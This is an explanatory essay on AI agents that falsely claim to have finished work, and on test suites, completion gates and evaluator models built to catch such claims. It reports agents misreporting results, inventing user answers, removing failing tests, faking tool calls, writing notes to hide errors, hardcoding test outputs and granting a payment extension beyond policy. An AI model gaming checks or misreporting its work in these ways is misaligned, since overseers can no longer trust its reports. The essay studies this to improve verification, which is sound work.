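A false completion claim could be an honest mistake, a habit that training has rewarded, or an attempt to deceive. Deception here means the model internally represents the claim as false and makes it anyway to make someone believe it. The OverclaimBench labels don't distinguish between these explanations, because they are based only on whether the trajectory contradicts the report.

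Some cases look like mistakes. In one SWE-chat session, an agent had to interview a user about a product, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. After each one, the agent wrote in its private reasoning that the user had made a specific choice. The agent then recorded these choices as the user's decisions. Transluce rated the case severe because the agent had no basis for what it wrote, but the reasoning contains no sign that the agent knew the answers were invented.

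In another session described by Transluce, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user, with a green tick, that the integration tests had been converted. This is better evidence of deception because the agent had the true account when it wrote the report. But in the same reasoning it also described most of the core functionality as intact, so it may have treated the missing test as a minor detail.

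*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers? (2025)* interprets agents' behavior in a more ordinary situation as deception. When a file or web address is unavailable, agents simulate the outcome and report it confidently, without mentioning the problem. The users in these tests made only harmless requests and never encouraged the agent to lie, so pressure from the user was not the cause. But a model could produce the same report out of habit, without intending to deceive.

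Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could create such a habit. If graders can't distinguish finished work from a convincing report of it, training rewards the report even when the work is unfinished. If the training tasks are so easy that models always do the work they describe, no false report ever earns a reward, but the model may still learn to claim completion instead of achieving it. The difference would appear only later, on long or tedious tasks. Better graders would address the first problem, but the second requires training tasks on which models might skip work.

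Some direct evidence supports the account based on graders. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. In 48.4% of the OverclaimBench runs where the later GPT-5.6 models did not complete the review, they still falsely claimed that they had. The training may still have helped, since nobody ran the earlier models on the same tasks. It may also have taught the models to admit failure on impossible tasks without teaching them to admit skipping boring ones.

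The evidence is mixed on whether false claims are more common on harder tasks, as they should be if they come from avoiding laborious work. METR, an independent evaluator that Smyth and colleagues cite, found more cheating on its hardest tasks. In Advani's AppWorld data, however, false claims made up a larger share of failures on easy tasks than on harder ones, although this doesn't show how common they were among all runs.

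A trained habit seems to best explain the OverclaimBench results as a whole. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If agents had simply lost count, they should make this error less often when much of the material is unread. But the amount agents read varied by task and model, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

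Experiments could separate the explanations more directly. Researchers could let an agent finish its review and then, just before it writes the report, show it a list of the files it hasn't opened. If false claims come from poor tracking, most of them should disappear. If many remain, researchers could tell some of the agents that a program will compare the report with the log. They would have to do this after the review, because an earlier warning might make the agent read more files. If the false claims come from a fixed habit, they should continue at about the same rate, while an agent that intends to deceive has a reason to become more honest or to tamper with the log.

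Another approach is to ask the agent for a separate confession. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it had violated its instructions. If an agent's confession correctly listed the files it had skipped, that information must have been available to it, so missing information wouldn't explain its claim of success. The confession still wouldn't prove deception, because the agent may not have considered whether it had skipped any files until it was asked.

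Models sometimes act to conceal what they have done. IANS reports that in one training exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote task summaries for future versions of itself that included instructions to hide errors. Smyth and colleagues also cite METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect the records of their actions, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A harness that checks an agent's report against a log therefore has to keep that log where the agent can't edit it.

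## Running tests to decide that code is finished

A coding agent can check its work by running the program, so it does not have to rely on its own opinion. A software test is a short program that runs part of the code on chosen inputs and reports an error if the result differs from the expected one. If the success condition is that all tests pass, a checker can often evaluate it within minutes. How much passing shows about the code depends on which tests ran and who wrote them.

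### One repair from start to submission

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, a benchmark for tests that agents write, describe a bug in Caddy, an open-source web server. A setting called default_bind lists the network addresses on which the server listens. With more than one address in the list, Caddy failed to read its configuration and didn't start. The fix had to accept several addresses and still let individual sites override the setting. An agent would typically repair this in five steps:

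1. Reproduce the bug. The agent runs Caddy with two addresses and gets an error. This shows that the agent can trigger a failure, ideally the one the user reported.
2. Edit the code and run the same configuration again. If Caddy now starts, the edit has changed what happens with that configuration. Caddy might still ignore a site's override.
3. Run the project's existing tests. A pass shows that the edit hasn't broken anything these tests cover. It is no evidence that the bug is gone if the same tests also passed while the bug was there.
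4. Write new tests and run them. A pass shows that the code does what the agent believes it should do, at least on the tested inputs.
5. Submit the patch, which is the set of edits to the code. This is the completion claim, and it adds no evidence.

An agent that didn't see the failure before its edit can't tell whether the edit fixed anything, because the configuration it tried may already have worked.

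### How SWE-bench scores a repair

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for this kind of work, consists of real issues (bug reports and feature requests) that developers of open-source projects have already resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the two sets of tests that then score the patch. Fail-to-pass tests ($F$) fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. Pass-to-pass tests ($P$) pass in both versions. If $R \circ p$ is the old code $R$ with the agent's patch $p$ applied, then

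$$\text{resolved}(p) = \mathbf{1}[\text{every test in } F \cup P \text{ passes on } R \circ p].$$

The tests in $F$ check whether the patch resolves the issue, and those in $P$ check whether it breaks something else. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks another tested feature scores zero.

The harness adds the tests from the human fix only after the agent has stopped. An agent with access to them could edit them or write code that handles only their inputs, and the score would no longer measure whether it can recognise a finished repair by itself. The harness in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) deletes the project's version history before the run, because the agent might find the human fix there. After the agent exits, the harness restores any test files it needs that the agent has edited, removes new files that would collide with the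 hidden tests, and checks that the test program can find those tests. If it finds none, the run counts as a failure, because a test program with nothing to run may report success.

An agent can't use hidden tests to decide when to stop, though they can show afterward whether it stopped at the right time. In ordinary work these tests usually don't exist, because they come from a fix that somebody has already written.

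Hidden tests also accept wrong patches. Developers wrote them to check one particular fix, and *SWE-ABS* (2026) points out that they can therefore miss errors in other patches. The paper's method strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for quality. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a 2024 audit of a GPT-4 agent. Of the agent's successes, 31.1% were suspicious because the tests were weak, and 32.7% were on issues where the description or comments contained the solution. Removing both groups lowered the agent's share of resolved issues from 12.5% to 4.0%.

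Epoch AI estimates that only 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are flawed, meaning incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. That definition may not cover a clear, solvable task with weak tests. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measures progress at the frontier, partly because of its test design.

### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

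An agent that misunderstands an issue can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the self-test, so the test passes even though the code is wrong. Self-tests are good at catching code that doesn't do what the agent intended, but much worse at showing that the agent intended the right thing.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. On 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified, tests written by Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, accepted 30% of wrong patches and 68% of correct ones. The median test contained no assertions (statements that compare a result with an expected value), so it could fail only if the program crashed.

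Only 23.5% of the patches that passed these tests were correct. That figure depends heavily on the mix of patches. If a share $\pi$ of them is correct, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.68\,\pi}{0.68\,\pi + 0.30\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The published rates imply that $\pi$ was only about 12%. The model resolved about a third of the issues on its first attempt. At that value of $\pi$, a passing patch would be correct about half the time. The figure for an agent testing its own patch is probably lower, because the formula leaves out the shared misunderstanding.

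Asking the agent to check again doesn't seem to help. Mohsin and colleagues let it audit each patch up to three times, running tests and revising as it saw fit. Between 78 and 85% of the audits changed no code. With audits, the agent resolved 36.8% of all 500 issues, compared with 37.8% in a single attempt without them, and used 4.6 times as many steps.

An agent can improve this check with little extra computation by running its test twice, once with the patch and once without it. If the test passes both times, it never exercised the bug. Mohsin and colleagues built this comparison into a search over several candidate repairs, which also ran the project's own tests and checked that the agent's test reached the changed lines. The search resolved 52.8% of issues, against 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts, and took fewer than half as many steps. Without the comparison, the search resolved 47.4%.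 The comparison can't reveal a misunderstanding of the issue that affects both the patch and the test, because it shows only that the patch changed the behaviour the test measures.

Tests written by much stronger models are also unreliable. Lu and colleagues asked 12 combinations of model and harness to write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches from many agents. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests. The tasks and patches differ from those Mohsin and colleagues used, so the rates aren't directly comparable with Qwen3-Coder's.

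| Model | Fails on the old code, passes with the human fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is a very strict measure because the tests must give the correct result for the human fix and for an average of 133 other patches per task. The researchers had also removed tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce, so these models would probably do better on ordinary issues.

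More surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only half of the correct patches. A harness that relied on such tests would send many agents back to work on repairs they had already finished. But an agent that writes both the code and the test can make the code meet any extra requirement in the test. Self-tests in normal use therefore probably produce fewer false rejects and more false accepts than the table shows.

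GPT-5.6 Sol's test for the Caddy bug made both errors. It looked valid because it failed on the old code and passed with the human fix. But it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also rejected a patch that they accept, because it required an error when default_bind is empty. The issue doesn't specify either behaviour, so part of the disagreement comes from gaps in the issue, and a careful human tester could have made the same choices.

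### Passing tests and mergeable code

Code that passes every hidden test may still be unusable. In open-source projects, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. METR has twice compared whether code passes tests with whether it is good enough to merge.

In *Research Update* (2025), METR ran an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large projects. The agent passed the human developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing pull request mergeable. The original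 developers had averaged 1.3 hours per whole task. With only four passing cases, these numbers are rough. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the code.

In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing who had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the agents' merge rates by 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

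The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches from agents as often as they reject good patches from people, which nobody can check directly. Still, a 24-point difference with a standard error of 2.7 is hard to explain by noise alone.

Whether these rejections count as false accepts by the tests depends on the success condition. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to resolve the issue or for breaking other code, and those are false accepts under any success condition. They rejected others for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions. The agents that wrote those patches had finished if the task was only to fix the bug, but not if it was to produce a change that the project could use.

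Patches that failed the tests were rarely valid. Maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems, so the study is better evidence about the limits of tests than about what current agents can do. A harness can also easily automate some of what maintainers look for, by running a formatter and checking for missing documentation along with the tests, but somebody has to read the code to tell whether it is needlessly complicated.

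### Making the tests pass without doing the task

An agent told to work until the tests pass can change the tests, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls test-oracle tampering, or write code that works only for those tests, which it calls visible-test overfitting. Tampering includes editing expected outputs and marking tests to be skipped. An example of overfitting is code that looks for the file names used in the tests. The cases vary in seriousness. In one tampering case, an agent acknowledged that it was not supposed to modify the tests, then added its own test file to the project's test folder. That broke the rule but made no existing test easier to pass.

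*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the wider problem by having agents write 30 programs, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had a pass rate 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

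The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program that managed the run kept the version with the best visible score and discarded the real compiler. A harness that stops at a target score on visible tests could also accept a program that only looks up answers.

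Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together, or the program mishandled unusual inputs. Their term for the whole gap, "reward hacking", is therefore too broad. The gap shows how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, but it is weak evidence of how often agents cheat.

The available remedies all have costs:

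- A developer can keep some tests hidden from the agent. Somebody has to write them, and each time the harness reports a hidden failure back to the agent, it reveals part of what that test checks.
- The harness can restore the original test files before the final run. This is cheap, but it also undoes legitimate changes, which an agent has to make when the requested behaviour contradicts an old test. It wouldn't have stopped the fake compiler, because Codex had left the tests alone.
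- A developer can give the agent more visible tests. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points. They suggest that the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on closely connected code.

### One bug and three kinds of test

In the database task, one agent's program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each query operation, and its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The program therefore failed on queries such as one listing the departments whose average salary is above $50,000. That query has to join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the rows by department name, and filter the groups.

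A unit test checks one function or feature by itself. Here the join test and the grouping test both pass, because the bug appears only when a query combines a join with grouping. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would, and the salary query exposes the bug immediately.

Mutation testing checks the tests by introducing small faults into the code, one at a time. If no test fails when a fault is introduced, the tests have a gap. But mutation testing could easily miss the database bug, because the bug is a missing connection between two pieces of code, and mutation can only change code that exists. If the join test catches every fault in the join code and the grouping test catches every fault in the grouping code, the tests get a perfect mutation score even though the salary query still fails.

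| Criterion for stopping | What a pass shows | Database bug | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests pass | Each feature works alone on the tested inputs | Missed | Low |
| End-to-end tests pass | The features work together in the tested uses | Found, if a test combines joining and grouping | Slower runs, and failures that are harder to trace |
| Tests catch every mutant | The tests notice these particular faults | Probably missed | One test run per mutant |

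Mutation testing is better at exposing tests that check almost nothing. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail. Its test covered a case where the function had nothing to do, and asserted that the function returned 0 and left both messages in the mailbox. The test still passed after the benchmark replaced the whole function with "return 0". A test with unread messages would have failed, because the real function marks them as read.

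A perfect mutation score is also weaker evidence than it sounds when there are few mutants. If the tests catch all of $M$ mutants drawn at random, Mohsin and colleagues give a 95% upper limit on the share of such mutants that the tests would miss:

$$\rho \le 1 - 0.05^{1/M}.$$

For the eight mutants in the worked example, the limit is 31%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 mutants, and therefore 59 test runs. The limit applies only to mutants of the same kind, and agents' real mistakes may be quite different.

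Mohsin and colleagues also used mutants to train Qwen3-Coder to write better tests, after a first stage of training on examples of repairs. After this training, the median test had 11 assertions. The tests accepted 12.6% of wrong patches, down from 30%, and 80% of correct ones, up from 68%. The model also resolved 43.0% of the issues on its first attempt, up from 31.9%. The improvement carried over only partly to realistic errors. The tests rejected 91% of mutants made by familiar rules, but only 74% of wrong patches that independent systems wrote while trying to fix the issue. The training also needed trustworthy tests to identify which mutants were wrong, so it is limited to tasks that already have such tests.

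When a harness has to decide whether a repair is finished, end-to-end tests of the requested behaviour are probably the best use of a limited budget. Mutation testing is most useful when the agent wrote the tests itself, and restricting it to the lines the agent changed keeps the number of runs manageable.

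## Requiring recorded evidence before the agent may stop

An agent can run good tests, see one fail and still report success, unless the harness requires the tests to pass before the agent can stop. A completion gate enforces this kind of requirement, using test results or any other evidence. When the agent proposes to stop, a program ends the run only if the evidence shows that certain named conditions hold. Otherwise, the program sends the agent back to work.

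*StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill a spreadsheet with the host cities of three yearly machine-learning conferences from 2013 to 2019. The agent claimed to be done when 8 of the 21 cells were filled. The gate rejected that claim and accepted a later one, when all 21 were filled. A gate can catch only the errors its conditions test for, so a check for empty cells would also accept a sheet full of wrong cities.

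### When a tool reports success

The simplest condition concerns a single tool call. Agents usually treat a tool's response as an accurate account of what changed. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, list four situations in which this goes wrong:

- The server makes the change, but the connection times out and the agent sees an error.
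- The change has happened, but a database read immediately afterwards still returns the old data.
- Only part of the change has happened, and the tool may still report success.
- Another process has altered the record since the agent last read it, so the agent's change fails.

Their remedy is a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the world after the call. For an agent that has to record an invoice, it is

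$$C(S') = [\text{row exists}] \wedge [\text{invoice number matches}] \wedge [\text{amount matches}],$$

where $S'$ is the state after the call. Checking only that the row exists isn't enough, because a partial write can create the row and leave the amount blank.

The check returns true, false or unknown. A wrapper around the tool accepts the call if the result is true and repeats it if false. If the result is unknown, the wrapper waits and checks again, since the change may not be visible yet. Each repeated call carries the same identifier as the original, so a server that supports these identifiers can ignore duplicates.

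Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator with planted faults. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, an agent that repeated failed calls without checking completed the task in 16 of 25 runs, while an agent with the wrapper completed it in all 25. The wrapper also reduced the share of runs with duplicated actions from 72% to 20%. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying did about as well as checking and then retrying, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

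However, the published wrapper runs the check only after an ambiguous response, such as a timeout. It accepts a plain "success" without checking, so it would miss a partial write that the tool reported as complete. A completion gate has to check after success messages too.

Checking every tool call doesn't show that the whole task is finished. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that adds a tool's result to the agent's recorded state only if the postcondition holds, but its loop ends as soon as the model gives an answer. An agent could therefore make two verified changes, forget a third and stop.

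### Correct-looking calls and wrong databases

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. ThinkingBox is a test environment built to catch such failures. Its benchmark has 507 simulated business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempts every workflow 20 times from the same starting records, and, as in τ-bench, a program checks the final database. In 30 of the workflows, a model also judges the agent's last message, for example by checking whether it told the customer that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

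Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, report that the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 66.5% of its runs. They also took 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and counted how many would have passed a weaker check:

| What the weaker check requires | Failed runs it would accept |
|---|---|
| A closing message that marks the task as done and asks no question | 84.9% |
| The same, and at least one call that changes data | 80.9% |
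| The same, and no explicit error in the last tool response | 67.2% |

A harness that stopped on all three signals together would have wrongly accepted 44% of all 121,680 runs. The most common fault, a wrong value in a field, occurred in 77.6% of the failed runs, and unwanted extra changes occurred in 43.3%.

In one failed run, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay $210. The agent verified the customer's identity and looked up the payment history, which showed two earlier extensions in 12 months, the maximum for this type of customer. It granted a third anyway and closed the support ticket. Every tool call succeeded, and the agent's closing message accurately described what it had done.

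Runs like this one, without any tool error, are less common than the 67.2% suggests, because that figure is based only on the last tool response. Li and colleagues assigned each failed run to one main category. On average across models, 79.9% of failed runs were assigned to tool errors and failed lookups from which the agent hadn't recovered, and another 10.3% to incorrect changes that the tool carried out.

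ThinkingBox can detect these errors because people prepared the correct final database for every task. A harness that handles a new request has no correct database to compare against, so its gate needs conditions that a program can test without one.

### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a gate of this kind, called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), for tasks that end in an answer. Suppose an agent has to report how much a shop's sales rose from March to April. The gate would work as follows:

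1. The contract lists what the answer must contain. Here it is one number, the difference between two sales totals for this shop, one for March and one for April. The agent can't write or change the contract during the run.
2. The ledger collects a receipt for every tool call. A receipt records which call it was, where the returned value came from, whether the call succeeded, and which shop and dates the data covers. It also holds hashes, short codes computed from the inputs and the response, which reveal later changes to either.
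3. To stop, the agent submits a certificate. This states the answer, the receipts that support it and the operation that produced it, in this case subtraction.
4. The program checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, that no required item is missing, and that each cited receipt exists and records a successful call.
5. The program compares the scope of each receipt with the contract. A receipt for May, or for another shop, fails.
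6. The program replays the calculation from the recorded values. It permits only the operations named in the contract, and the result must match the agent's answer within a set tolerance.

If any check fails, the program returns "continue" and a code for the reason. The decision does not involve a language model. An accepted certificate shows that the answer follows from the records, so if the sales database is wrong, the answer will be wrong too.

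Liu first tested the gate on fixed records of 36 tasks with generated data. Each task had one correctly finished version and eight versions with a planted fault, such as a missing item, evidence about the wrong entity or a citation of a nonexistent receipt. ECT accepted all 36 correct versions and none of the 288 faulty ones. The main comparison, a stopping rule from an existing agent system, accepted 252 of the faulty versions.

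In the second experiment, a language model ran live, choosing each step and calling simulated tools. It attempted each of 22 tasks three times from a finished state and three times from an unfinished one. The main comparison was with the same existing rule inside its full controller, which can also attempt a recovery.

| Stopping rule | Faulty records accepted (of 288) | Correct records not accepted (of 36) | Live runs stopped too early (of 66) | Live runs completed with support (of 132) |
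|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 252 | 0 | 47 | 84 |
| Existing rule in its controller | – | – | 40 | 92 |
| Model that reads the whole record | 56 | 18 | 18 | 64 |
| Comparison with the known correct answer | 144 | 0 | – | – |
| ECT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The figure of 252 reflects the weakness of the existing rule more than the strength of ECT. The rule decided all these cases by built-in shortcuts, without consulting a language model, and accepted seven of the eight faults in every task. The model that read the whole record is a more demanding comparison because it accepted far fewer faulty records, though it also failed to accept half of the correct ones.

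A check with access to the correct answers still passed 144 faulty records, presumably because four of the eight types of fault spoil the evidence without changing the answer. Such a check is enough for a user who only wants the right number, but an auditor also needs to know where the number came from.

In the live experiment, ECT never stopped too early, and it completed slightly more runs than the controller. It accepted all the starts that were already finished, so the totals imply that it completed 31 of the 66 unfinished ones and left the other 35 incomplete. The gate therefore turned many false completions into unfinished runs, which is an improvement, but the tasks in those runs still need to be completed.

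ECT used an average of 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, adding about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each run. These figures exclude the work of writing the contracts.

The main limitation is that Liu designed the planted faults around the same requirements that the gate checks, so a perfect score on them shows little more than that the program works as intended. On three types of fault kept out of the first experiment, ECT stopped too early in none of 18 runs and the controller in 6, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The tasks were also synthetic, and each fault occurred equally often, so the results don't show how many false completions such a gate would prevent in ordinary use.

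### The No False Success theorem

In *Goal-Autopilot*, Deng (2026) proves that, under three premises, an agent can't end a run with a false success. In this system, a language model first turns the goal into a series of steps, each with a check that a program can run. The harness then works through the steps and sets the status to "done" only at the end of the series. If a step keeps failing its check, the run stalls.

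Let $G$ be the goal and $g_s$ the condition that step $s$ is supposed to achieve. The premises are:

1. Checks never pass wrongly. If the check for step $s$ passes, then $g_s$ holds.
2. The model can't set the final status itself. A run reaches "done" only if every check on its path actually ran and passed.
3. The passed gates together imply the goal:

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{s \,\in\, \text{path}} g_s\Big) \Rightarrow G.$$

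If the status is "done", every check on the path ran and passed, so every $g_s$ holds and therefore $G$ holds. A check that wrongly fails can only stall the run, so as long as the premises are true, all the system's errors are false rejects.

The proof also needs an assumption that Deng doesn't list, which is that a condition stays true after its check passes. The last step requires all the conditions to hold together at the end, but a passed check shows only that $g_s$ held when the check ran. An agent could pass a check in step 2 and break the same condition in step 5. The harness can largely fix this by rerunning every check just before it stops.

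It is hard to write checks that never pass wrongly. Robot success checkers and the hidden tests in SWE-bench both accept unfinished work, although people wrote them with some care. Deng treats the premise that checks never pass wrongly as a property of the program that runs them, and verifies it with unit tests. Those tests can show that the program reports each result correctly, but not that a check tests its condition. Showing that requires running the check on deliberately incomplete work, as in the audit of robot checkers. The premise becomes trivially true if $g_s$ is defined as whatever the check tests, but the argument then depends entirely on the third premise.

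Keeping the model from setting the final status is the easiest of the three to achieve. The harness has to store the status, the checks, their results and the run log where the agent can't change them. Deng stores the run's state in a file under version control, which lets people trace changes afterwards, but preventing changes requires file permissions or a separate machine.

The premise that the passed gates imply the goal is the weakest, because a language model writes the plan. In one early run, the goal was a program called hello.py with a passing test. The plan named the file hellopy.py and had no check for the test, so the agent satisfied every check and the harness reached a false success even though it followed its rules correctly. Deng added an audit that compares the plan with the goal before work starts. A short script looks for missing file names and for words such as "test"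 and "reject", and a language model then looks for subtler omissions. The audit catches gross errors, but a plan can contain all the right words and still not imply the goal.

### What the gates did in practice

Deng tested Goal-Autopilot and two systems without such gates on 70 coding tasks. Each system ran every task five times with each of three models, for 1,050 runs per system. Twenty tasks were small programs with known pitfalls, and 50 were real software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

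| System | False successes | Share of all runs | Share of its success claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 10 | 0.95% | 11% |
| Reflexion, which retries after reflecting on its errors | 85 | 8.1% | 48% |
| StateFlow, which follows steps without enforced checks | 263 | 25.0% | 47% |

At least one premise must have been false in each run that the first row counts as a false success. Deng attributes these false successes to plans that didn't cover the goal.

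The low rate is much less impressive given how often Goal-Autopilot stalled. It stalled in 928 runs, and in 866 of these (82% of all its runs) the audit rejected the plan before the agent took any action. It solved none of the SWE-bench Lite issues, and all five of its success claims on them were false. On the small programs, it made false claims in 1.7% of runs and StateFlow did so in 3.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

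A harness that never lets any agent finish would also satisfy the theorem, so the false-success rate means little without the completion rate. Deng argues that a stall is better than a confident wrong answer when nobody is watching, which is right for an overnight job that changes production software. But the experiment mostly measured a strict plan audit, so it provides little evidence about how well executing checks catches false claims once an agent is at work.

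### Does a gate only move the problem?

An obvious objection to all these designs is that deciding whether a contract describes a finished task may be as hard as deciding whether the task is finished. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this with their formula for the customer task, which requires an active status and an activation time but omits the welcome message. At the highest fault rate, their wrapped agent scored 100% even though a fifth of its runs contained duplicated actions, so the success measure must have allowed some duplicates.

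The difficulty remains without a contract. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for desktop agents that has no task-specific conditions. A separate model reads the user's instruction and inspects the saved files, without seeing the agent's account of its work. On a benchmark of 108 long tasks, the gate passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results. It could recognise a missing or unsaved file, but when the agent had misread a source and entered a wrong value, the gate tended to misread the source in the same way. Even so, the agent fully completed 26.9% of tasks with the gate and 23.1% without it. The difference is only four tasks, so it is weak evidence that catching simple faults helps.

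The best reply to the objection is that the problem is easier to handle in a contract. People can write the contract before the run, when no agent is trying to finish, and can review it and test it on deliberately incomplete work. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) offers a useful way to review a contract. It separates the contract that a program needs from the one that its code enforces, and marks requirements that appear only in the prompt, where nothing verifies them. The insurance agent's limit on extensions was one such requirement.

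One contract can also cover many tasks. For example, a single rule limiting the number of extensions covers every customer who asks for one, though the harness should apply it before the agent grants the extension. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes computer-checkable mathematics and uses the same gate for every proof task. The file must compile, and each requested theorem must have a proof. A later review still has to check which unproved assumptions the proof depends on and whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

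Software may eventually write some of these requirements. *Contract2Tool* (2026) notes that systems that rely on tool contracts usually assume someone has supplied them, and it tries to learn each tool's preconditions and effects from evidence of how the tool behaves. Such a contract can specify that a refund tool creates a refund, but not whether a particular customer should get one.

The objection is therefore strongest where each task needs a new contract and the same kind of model writes both the contract and the work, as in Goal-Autopilot. It is much weaker for routine requests under a stable policy, where a company can reuse one careful contract for thousands of runs. Agents also still produce empty booking fields, blank cells and missing receipts, which a short contract can catch.

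## A second model that decides whether to continue

A completion gate needs conditions that a program can test. Users often find it easier to describe the finished state in a sentence, and a language model can compare that sentence with the record of the run. Claude Code's /goal command makes this comparison at the end of every turn, when the agent would normally hand control back to the user.

Suppose a user types "/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean", where the lint step is a program that looks for style errors and likely mistakes. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes what follows:

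1. The agent receives the condition as its instruction and works until it would normally stop.
2. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to the evaluator, a small, fast model (Anthropic's Haiku by default).
3. The evaluator returns a verdict with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the agent takes the reason as guidance. "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved. "Impossible" clears it and records it as failed.

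If a subagent or background command is still running, Claude Code postpones the check.

A rejection is useful because it comes with a reason. If the evaluator returns "the tests pass, but the lint step hasn't run", the agent can run the lint step next.

Users can also add a limit to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns". Read literally, such a condition is met at turn 20 even if tests are still failing, so Claude Code could record an unfinished goal as achieved.

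### Scripts, second models and self-assessment

The /goal command is a shortcut for one kind of Stop hook. A hook is an action that users attach to an event in Claude Code, and a Stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, the hook can run a script, ask a model a question, or start a second agent with its own tools.

For the example above, a script is the better choice because it can run the tests and the lint step itself, and its verdict doesn't depend on a model's reading of the conversation. But exit codes are easy to get wrong. A script blocks the stop by exiting with code 2, whereas test programs commonly exit with code 1 when a test fails. For most events, Claude Code treats code 1 as a fault in the hook and lets the action proceed. A script that only ran the tests and passed on their exit code would therefore probably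 let the agent stop with failing tests.

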